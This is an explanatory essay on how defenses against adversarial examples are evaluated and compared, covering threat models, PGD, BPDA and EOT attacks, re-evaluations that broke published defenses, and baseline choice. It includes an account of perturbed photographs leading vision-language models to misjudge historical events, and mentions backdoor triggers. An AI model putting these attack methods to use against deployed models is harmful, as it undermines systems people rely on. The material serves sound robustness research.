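# Comparing new defenses against adversarial examples with earlier and broken ones

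## Background: how defenses are tested and what it means for one to be broken

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For more than a decade they have proposed defenses, some of which change how the network learns, some clean up the picture before the network processes it, and some try to detect and reject altered pictures. A paper that proposes a new defense normally compares its results with those of earlier defenses. But other researchers have since defeated many of those earlier defenses, so the accuracy reported in their original papers no longer holds.

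Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) give a current example in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They slightly altered the photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing and asked ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking whether the event was real. The model answered that the image was fake. Across eight altered photographs of historical events, six vision-language models gave wrong verdicts at rates ranging from 37.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview).

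The limit on the alteration was 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an attack could change each number by at most 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This constraint is usually written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the limit. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Some defenses use the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. A change of 8/255 is small but not always invisible, and Zhang and colleagues concede that an attentive viewer may notice it in a high-resolution picture.

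### Threat models and robust accuracy

The limit is one part of a threat model, which is a description of the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a defense should withstand. The attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific wrong label (a targeted attack). An attacker with black-box access cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works.

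In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) assume white-box access by default. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the opponent knows the whole system apart from a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defense may keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input, but not a single fixed random vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtraction.

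Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An image counts towards the true figure only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted alteration, and there are too many alterations to check. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 options for each. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fools the model on 40 images out of 100, those 40 are certainly vulnerable, but a stronger attack might also fool it on some of the other 60. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

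Further attacks can only lower that upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the researchers count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. For example, if one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 of a 100-image test set and another succeeds on images 21 to 50, each alone suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, but the two together show that it is at most 50%.

For some networks, researchers can prove that no alteration within the limit changes the label the network gives a particular image. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but they note that a proof applies only to the specific images it covers. They also estimated in 2019 that the best unproven defenses were often orders of magnitude more robust than any provable ones. Most published comparisons therefore rely on attacks,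 which give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a gap between two defenses may partly reflect how hard someone tried to attack each.

### Gradients in attack and defense

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A loss function L(x, y) measures how far the network's output for image x is from the true class y, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest. PGD starts at a random point within the limit, takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed, and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. For an ℓ∞ limit each step is

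x_(i+1) = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Proj does the pulling back. A single step of this kind from the original image is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is quick, and much too weak to serve as the only test of a defense.

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), posed the task as a two-level game in which the inner player looks for the alteration that raises the loss most and the outer player adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In practice, they run PGD on the training images and train on the results. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the worst alteration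 is a valid direction for improving the weights if the functions are continuously differentiable. However, PGD finds the worst alteration only approximately, and training against alterations within one kind of limit gives only partial protection against those within other kinds.

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of an undefended network whose final outputs are rounded to very fine steps. The rounding makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, so naive PGD has no gradient to follow, but the network is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker could simply delete the rounding. Masking can show up in the results as a one-step attack doing better than PGD, a black-box attack doing better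 than a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on the alteration still failing on some images. None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working.

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) lets an attacker get around components that have no usable gradient. The network computes its output as usual, but when the attacker computes gradients backwards through it, a smooth function with similar outputs replaces the component. If the component only cleans up an image and returns something close to its input, the attacker can use the identity function, which passes the gradient through as though the component were absent. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must replace the component only in the backward pass, because replacing it in both directions made some attacks many times less effective and others useless.

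Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defenses that make random choices for every input. The gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the gradient from the next, so at each step the attacker follows the average gradient over several draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues originally devised EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint.

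### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is an existing attack that researchers run without adapting it to the defense. They design an adaptive attack after the defense is fully specified, using their knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider results against fixed attacks to be of very limited value, because those attacks were tuned against older defenses. If the designers change the defense after testing it, the attack has to account for the change.

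Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random during classification, shows how much a test result can depend on the attack. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, and fixed a numerical fault in the gradient computation. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

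The problem persists with newer tools. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack, a common fixed set of four attacks, overestimates the robustness of defenses that add dummy classes to a classifier's output. Standard attacks push an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Against these defenses, that is a dummy class, and the attack stops there even though it has not defeated the defense.

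An adaptive attack can be too weak to show that a defense is broken. Another defense resized and padded each image at random, and its designers accounted for this in their attack by using a small set of fixed patterns. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and they called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran EOT over the whole distribution and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues later found that the tests of thirteen more defenses were also too weak, although nearly all of them had included adaptive attacks.

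### Degrees of a break

A defense is broken when an attack within its threat model reduces its robustness substantially below the claimed level. Broken defenses differ in how much robustness they retain, which matters for any later comparison.

A stronger attack can reduce a defense's accuracy to zero. The paper introducing Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to make different errors, reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 10% just by taking more and larger PGD steps. They reached 0% by also repeating the attack and adding a second one that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original.

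Accuracy may instead fall to that of the base model without the defense. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images before classifying it, and its designers applied it to a network that already had a form of adversarial training. They reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same network without the defense. Nearly all of the remaining robustness came from the network, so the 43.9% alone could make Mixup Inference look like a moderately good defense. Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy, so for a defense built on one, falling to the base model's accuracy means falling to nearly zero.

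A break may also be partial and leave the defense some way above its base. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and classifies the replacement. Its claimed accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 96%. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 55%, which, like any accuracy measured under attack, was only an upper bound. They had also found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect replacement step would have left these unchanged, but the real step was imprecise and altered them enough to spoil the attack, so part of the defense's remaining accuracy came from this imprecision. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) combined a search through the generator's inputs with EOT and, in its 2019 revision, reported an accuracy of 3% within the same perturbation budget.

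An attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defense. If a defense is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, for example, adversarial examples with a small ℓ∞ change but an ℓ2 change above 1.5 do not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that such examples are still worth publishing, because they show that the defense may be of limited use in practice.

### The re-evaluation of the ICLR 2018 defenses

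Athalye and colleagues tested the methods in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine methods, LID, detects adversarial examples and was not proposed as a defense. The attacks kept to each paper's own threat model, which was an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 for most of the nine, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and an ℓ2 limit for the input transformations and Defense-GAN.

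| Method | How it works | Test data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | flags inputs by the distances to their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
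| Random resizing and padding | varies the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | substitutes the nearest generated image | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | adds examples made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

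The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. They count six of these as completely broken, including PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy, and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The two defenses that were not broken were both forms of adversarial training.

A defense that has not been broken can still be weak. Cascade adversarial training remained unbroken because it had already been properly attacked in the original paper, which claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% at the same limit.

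The table gives the accuracy of each defense on its own, but some of the designers also combined theirs with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. The original paper already contained a sign of the problem, because adversarial examples transferred from a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the designers' own white-box attack did. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no improvement.

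### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* grew out of this run of failures. Its nine listed authors came from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. Carlini and Athalye had broken defenses, while Mądry had led the work on one defense, PGD-based adversarial training, and Goodfellow had co-authored another, thermometer encoding. The group published the paper as a living document with an open source file and an author list that could change. The version of 18 February 2019 describes the errors common at the time, which they expected to go out of date. They counted about one re-evaluation for every ten new defense papers. Re-evaluation was also slow, and for the ICLR study, rebuilding the defenses had taken five times as long as attacking them.

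"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" includes a checklist sorted into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. It lists each item because that check would have exposed the faulty evaluations of several broken defenses. The paper describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defense could satisfy every one, while adversarial training as Madry and colleagues presented it, among the strongest defenses then known, did not satisfy them all. It advises against following the list mechanically, either to run an evaluation or to judge someone else's. A short entry on comparison with prior work advises researchers to check that nobody has already broken the defense they compare against.

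## Which baselines a new defense needs

A robust accuracy of 50% may be a large advance or a step backwards, depending on what the same network would have scored without the defense and what other methods already achieve. Each baseline tests a different explanation for a good result: the attack was weak, an older part of the system produced the robustness, an existing method would do as well if trained properly, or the gain came from extra computation that a simpler method could have used.

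### The undefended model

The easiest baseline to run is the same network trained in the usual way, with no defense. Comparing the two on clean images shows how much accuracy the defense loses. Carlini and colleagues count failing to report clean accuracy as a severe flaw in an evaluation. They note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and mistakes on attacked inputs do little harm.

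The undefended network's accuracy should fall to nearly zero under attack. If it stays at 30%, the attack is too weak or the perturbation limit too small to test much, and a defended network that keeps 40% has shown little. Gradient attacks work reliably on the undefended network, so Carlini and colleagues recommend using it to make adversarial examples and then trying them on the defended network, especially when the defense only adds layers to an existing network. The undefended network is a weak baseline, though, because ordinary adversarial training easily beats it.

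### Removing the new component, and testing it alone

Designers often add a new component to a network that already has adversarial training. To find out what the component contributes, they need to measure the network's robustness with neither, with only the component, with only adversarial training, and with both. Comparing the last two results shows what the component adds to adversarial training, and comparing the first two shows whether it gives any robustness on its own.

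Some parts of a defense only offset side effects of the parts meant to provide security. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the security parts and attacking what is left. If the network still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably interfering with the attack. Similarly, if raising a constant supposedly makes attacks harder, the attack should succeed when the constant is set low.

The k-winners-take-all defense shows why the combination needs its own baseline. In most image classifiers, each layer passes its outputs through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This defense instead keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed fraction of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are among the k largest, so the network's predictions change abruptly and its gradients become useless. The designers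 intended this effect. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for k-winners-take-all alone and 50.0% with adversarial training added.

Even at face value, the second figure was less impressive than the first might suggest. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for adversarial training alone at nearly the same limit, although on a different network. The designers' attacks were also weak, running for only 20 to 40 steps without repeats, and the black-box tests used adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom be used to refute a claim of 50% or lower.

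Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack succeeded mostly by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a clean image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when the input changed by no more than 0.1%. The gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, taken in pairs x + δ and x − δ, with δ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255. Averaging smoothed out the jumps and recovered the general slope. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the component alone and 0.16% for the combination.

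The combination was therefore much worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues give no figure for the same network trained adversarially with ReLU, but a difference in architecture could hardly explain the gap between 0.16% and 47%. The likely cause is a weak training attack, as with thermometer encoding, because k-winners-take-all also hides gradients during training. Many papers claim that combining their method with adversarial training works better than either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

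### Test-time defenses and their base networks

Some defenses do extra computation on every image they classify, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network to it. These defenses are added to a fixed, or static, network, so a baseline without the extra computation is easy to obtain. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10, assuming white-box access, including to any auxiliary networks. For some randomized defenses, they also fixed the random seed to separate the effect of the optimization from that of the randomness.

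The table compares the designers' claims with the new measurements and with the static network on its own. The last column gives the time to classify an image, divided by the static network's time. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for the control of activations, where it was 2/255.

| Defense | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static network alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural differential-equation layer (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
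| Clean-up with a hand-crafted objective and noise | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Clean-up with a hand-crafted objective, no noise | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Clean-up with an auxiliary network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Clean-up that also uses a set of extra images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Control of the network's activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Clean-up with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
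| Clean-up in a single gradient step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Clean-up with an energy-based generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

In the first five rows, the static network was already robust. Four of these defenses lowered its measured accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth left it unchanged at 66.6%, although its designers had claimed 79.2%. The other four defenses had weak static networks and improved on them. Croce and colleagues call these improvements minor, which is fair for three of them but not for the energy-based model, which raised accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7%. That is still far below what a robust static network achieves in a fraction of the time, so this defense needs to be compared with both its own undefended network and a robust static one.

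A comparison can include the right baseline and still be wrong, as SODEF shows. SODEF reports 53.69% robust accuracy for the static network alone and 57.76% with the defense added. The static network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. The evaluation used AutoAttack on SODEF both directly and by transferring adversarial images from the static network. But AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails to fool a network. Because the static network was robust, most of the transferred images were clean.

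Croce and colleagues instead ran a variant of PGD on the static network for 100 steps, pushing every image towards a confident error, and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, compared with 60.9% on the images transferred using AutoAttack and 53.9% for the static network. The difference of 17 images between SODEF and the static network is only weak evidence that SODEF does harm, but it is enough to remove the claimed gain of four points, which came from attacking SODEF less effectively than its baseline.

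### Well-tuned adversarial training

Most new defenses have to beat adversarial training, and its results vary a lot with how long and how carefully the network is trained. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Madry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tracked accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8%. It then fell steadily to 48.6%, while the network kept improving on its training images.

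Robust accuracy peaked and then fell during training on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it peaked at 37.3% and averaged 14.5% at the end. Networks trained on clean images rarely lose accuracy this way, so researchers used to ordinary training had reason to let adversarial training run to the end.

The choice of stopping point had distorted comparisons with newer methods. TRADES was widely regarded as a substantial improvement on adversarial training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Its designers had taken that figure from an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from partway through training. Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network themselves and measured both methods at both stages:

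| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, retrained | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The published TRADES figure is 8 points better than that of adversarial training at the end of its run, but the two methods differ by less than one point when both stop at the same stage. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping lets plain adversarial training match almost all the recent algorithmic improvements on it. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and none clearly beat early stopping alone except training with additional unlabelled images, which sometimes gave better networks but had erratic results. A defense that uses extra data therefore needs a baseline that uses the same data.

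The figures for the best checkpoints are somewhat too high, because Rice and colleagues chose those checkpoints by their accuracy on the test images. Proper early stopping uses a separate validation set. The bias applies to both methods, so it affects each method's figures more than the comparison between them. The 10-step attack was also fairly weak, and stronger attacks might lower all four figures.

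Static networks have improved since. Two of those in Croce and colleagues' study kept 63.0% and 66.6% accuracy at the same limit, against 53.9% for the TRADES network. A paper that compares its method only with adversarial training as Madry and colleagues ran it in 2017 now uses a weak baseline, even with early stopping. A faulty implementation of adversarial training weakens the baseline further, as happened in the paper on the defense SABRE.

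### The strongest surviving defense

A defense claimed to advance the state of the art needs to be compared with the most robust defense that has withstood serious attack. Public leaderboards are one place to find it. Five of the nine test-time defenses ended with robust accuracy well below 50%, which Croce and colleagues consider uncompetitive even with static networks of moderate size. Four of those five had improved on their own static networks, so each could have been presented as a success if that were the only comparison reported.

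A new defense and its baseline must share a threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense against small changes to every pixel and one against arbitrary changes to a few pixels. Ranking these two by robust accuracy is meaningless, because each accuracy is measured against a different kind of attack.

Detectors make this harder to judge. A detector may refuse to classify a suspicious image, and it succeeds if it either rejects an adversarial example or labels it correctly. That looks easier than always giving the correct label, and researchers turned to it when robust classification proved difficult. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and many of them failed even against an attacker who did not know which defense was in use.

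Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to compare a detector with a classifier. Suppose a detector and its classifier accept a clean image x and label it correctly, and either reject or correctly label every input within distance ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes of size up to ε/2. Given an input z, it searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that point.

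The proof takes two steps. If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z, then x itself lies within ε/2 of z, so the search always finds at least one accepted point. Let w be whichever accepted point it finds. By the triangle inequality,

‖w − x‖ ≤ ‖w − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so w lies within the range the detector withstands, and its label must be correct. The search would take far too long to run in practice. But the argument means that a claim about a detector is also a claim about a classifier. If the implied classifier would be much more robust than any that researchers have managed to build, the designers have either made a breakthrough they did not notice or, more plausibly, tested the detector with weak attacks. Tramèr found published detectors whose claims failed this check.

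*The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. This detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the network's class scores shift too much. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on an ordinary network. By Tramèr's argument, that figure should be compared with a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, and adversarial training already kept over 70% at almost exactly that limit. So even if the claim had held against every attack, and the detector had never rejected a clean image, it would have implied a classifier about as good as existing ones. The figure looks like a large advance only when compared with adversarial training's 47% at 8/255.

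The claim did not hold. Tramèr and colleagues changed each image so that its class scores matched those of a clean image from another class. The detector then caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise with EOT, it caught none, though it still rejected some clean images by mistake.

### A simple method of comparable cost

A complicated defense may do no better than a simple one with the same resources. *The Odds are Odd* had two versions, one with a single source of noise and one with ten. The ten-source version needed thousands of noise samples to classify a single image. Against the score-matching attack without EOT, it caught 10% of the adversarial examples, while the one-source version caught 17%. Keeping the same false alarm rate with ten tests instead of one required looser thresholds, which made each test easier to pass.

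Research on other uses of machine learning in security gives clearer examples. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) recommend that every evaluation include simple models and, where they suit the task, methods that involve no learning. They tested this advice on VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker found 81.8% of the flawed snippets, while a linear classifier that only checked which short sequences of symbols occurred in the code found 96.3% with one eighteenth as many parameters.

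In a second case, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a system that detects intrusions in network traffic, with a rule that used a single measurement. Kitsune computes 115 features for each data packet and feeds them to an ensemble of neural networks. The rule, which Arp and colleagues do not propose for real networks, counted packets in a ten-second window and raised an alarm if the number was unusually high or low. With one false alarm per thousand, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune 88.2%. The attack in the test data was so conspicuous that almost any method would have found it, so the data could not justify a complex system. Kitsune's designers could have learned this before publication by running the simple baseline.

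When a new defense against adversarial examples is compared with a baseline, computation at test time is often the most important thing to match. If a defense takes 176 times as long as the static network, its designers should compare it with a larger robust network, or several robust networks voting together, given the same time. Croce and colleagues raise the general question of how much robustness the extra computation adds, but leave it to further research.

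### What published papers compare against

Arp and colleagues also looked at how common inadequate baselines are. They selected 30 papers from ten years of four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware detection and finding flaws in code. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten kinds of error, and a third helped settle disagreements. One of these errors, "inappropriate baseline", covers evaluations with no baseline methods or too few. It was fully present in six of the 30 papers (20%). This is probably an underestimate, because they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear. But the papers describe security systems that use machine learning, and the rate may be higher or lower in papers on defenses against adversarial examples.

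A larger review, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), examined 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025 that propose defenses against a different attack, the backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model during training so that it misbehaves whenever the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The papers typically compared their method with five or six earlier defenses, though four made no such comparison. The newest of the most frequently used baselines dated from 2021. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

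A list of five or six baselines can look thorough but omit the past four years of work. Abad and colleagues advise authors to include both established and recent defenses, and to prioritize the variety of tests over their number. They also found that authors almost never report running time, which readers need to identify methods of comparable speed.

### What a small laboratory can leave out

One objection is that all this takes a lot of computing. If every paper had to meet the full standard, only well-funded groups could propose defenses. Abad and colleagues' experiments, 2,798 successful runs, took more than 170 days of computing time. Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training, and the baseline with the component removed may require a second full run. The strong attack that defeated k-winners-take-all computed about two million gradients for each image.

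Several of the baselines take much less work than this suggests. The undefended network usually exists already, because the designers started from it. If the defense works at test time, the version without the new component usually exists too. Researchers can often download an adversarially trained network and only have to attack it. Carlini and colleagues urge authors to release trained models, partly to help groups that lack the resources to train their own, and Rice and colleagues published a selection of theirs. When resources are limited, it is often best to add the new component to a downloaded robust network, because that network then serves as both the baseline without the component and the well-tuned adversarial training baseline.

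A smaller test set also saves a lot of compute. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 images for SODEF instead of the full 10,000. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points. This is small enough to detect a gain of ten points but not a gain of one, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise.

A small group can reasonably leave out older defenses that are weaker than adversarial training, since beating them adds nothing once the method has beaten adversarial training. It can also leave out large datasets and extra architectures if it limits its claims to the setting it tested. If it lacks the resources to run the strongest defense that has not been broken, it can quote an independently measured result for the same dataset and perturbation limit. It can then claim the state of the art only if its own result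 is higher under attacks of similar strength.

A comparison with the same defense minus its new component is necessary at any budget, because without it nobody can tell whether the new idea does anything. The attack on the new defense is also a poor place to save computing time. A group that runs ten baselines but tests its own method with only 20 steps of PGD will probably report a gain even if there is none.

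## Which number to report for an earlier defense

Researchers who use an earlier defense as a baseline may have several robust accuracies they could report for it. Its designers published one, later attacks may have produced lower ones, and the researchers may measure another themselves. These figures sometimes differ by tens of percentage points, enough to change which defense looks better.

### The lowest valid figure

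According to Carlini and colleagues, if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced this to 80%, new papers should report 80%, since the original result is wrong. The rule holds because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the defense's true robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench records such corrected figures in a "best known" column.

Applying the rule can reverse a ranking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent papers. For all but one model, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, a network by Wang and Zhang had a published accuracy of 58.6%, almost 12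 points above the 47.04% for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's network fell to 29.35%, almost 15 points below the 44.04% for adversarial training.

The number to report for an earlier defense is the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured on the same network and test images with an attack inside the threat model, which may not be the most recent figure. In the one case where AutoAttack did not improve on the published result, it left 52.84% accuracy, but the defense's designers had already measured 52.81% by running PGD from 180 starting points for 200 steps each. The designers' figure is therefore the one to report, though the difference is trivial.

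### The mismatch with the new defense's own figure

*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), a web page that the 2019 guidelines have since replaced, also warns against comparing a defense's results under fixed attacks with another's under adaptive attacks. If a new defense is 90% effective against some fixed attacks and an older one is only 10% effective against adaptive attacks, it would be wrong to conclude that the new one is 80 points better. Carlini called this the most common comparison in the literature. He likened it to ranking a simple network above an advanced one because the simple network scores 99% on handwritten digits and the advanced one 95% on CIFAR-10.

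These two pieces of advice conflict. The rule about corrected results requires a paper to report 10% for B, but Carlini warns against setting that 10% beside A's 90%. A paper that follows only the rule will often make its own method look better than it is, because outsiders may have spent years attacking the older defense while only the designers have attacked the new one.

The accuracy originally reported for a defense can be misleading. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone by 33 points under its designers' own attack, but trailed it by 17 points after Athalye and colleagues adapted an attack to the combination.

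Printing the older defense's original claim would put a number known to be false into the table, although it would restore the balance by taking both figures from the designers' own tests. It would also favour defenses whose designers had tested least. Cascade adversarial training, which made a modest but honest claim, would rank below many defenses whose accuracy later attacks reduced to zero.

Older defenses are also tested unevenly, because outsiders re-evaluate only a minority of them. In a table of corrected figures, a defense that no outsider has attacked keeps the figure from its original paper and may rank above a better one that has been attacked several times. Readers can allow for this only if the table lists which attack produced each figure and who ran it.

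### Why a higher measured accuracy is not proof

Write R_A for the true robust accuracy of defense A and U_A for the measured one. The measured figure is too high by the share of images that the attack failed to fool even though adversarial examples for them exist. If s_A is that share, then U_A = R_A + s_A, and for two defenses

U_A − U_B = (R_A − R_B) + (s_A − s_B).

The measured gap between two defenses is the true gap plus the difference between what the two attacks missed. For example, suppose A's measured accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%. If the attack on A missed 25% of the images and the attack on B missed 5%, the true accuracies are 35% and 45%, and B is more robust. When only its designers have attacked a new defense, their attacks probably missed more than the attacks on the earlier defense did, so the comparison is biased in the new defense's favour.

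Croce and Hein's results show that s can be large. The original attack missed at least the difference between the published figure and the AutoAttack figure, which was 64.25 points for one MNIST model. Errors of this size could account for the improvements that most papers claim.

A proof can settle the matter. If researchers have proved a lower bound L_A on A's robust accuracy and L_A is greater than U_B, then

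R_A ≥ L_A > U_B ≥ R_B,

and A is more robust on those test images, whatever attacks anyone invents later. Croce and Hein report such a case on MNIST at a limit of 0.3. The designers of one network had trained it so that its robustness could be proved, and had verified an accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two values. The other eight MNIST models kept at most 92.83% under attack and are therefore certainly less robust at that limit. The published figures had put a different model first, with 97.35%, which fell to 90.85% and fifth place under AutoAttack.

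This kind of result is rare. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training against large perturbations on datasets such as CIFAR-10. For most comparisons, researchers can only try to make s_A and s_B similar by attacking both defenses equally hard.

### Attacking both defenses equally hard

Running the same attack on both defenses is not enough to compare them fairly, because an attack may work well against one and fail against the other. Croce and Hein used two automatic versions of PGD that differed in the loss function and in whether they aimed at specific wrong classes. Madry and colleagues' network kept 44.75% accuracy under the first version and 44.28% under the second. A network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% under the first and 0.00% under the second. A paper that used only the first version would have ranked Pang and colleagues'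 network almost 45 points ahead.

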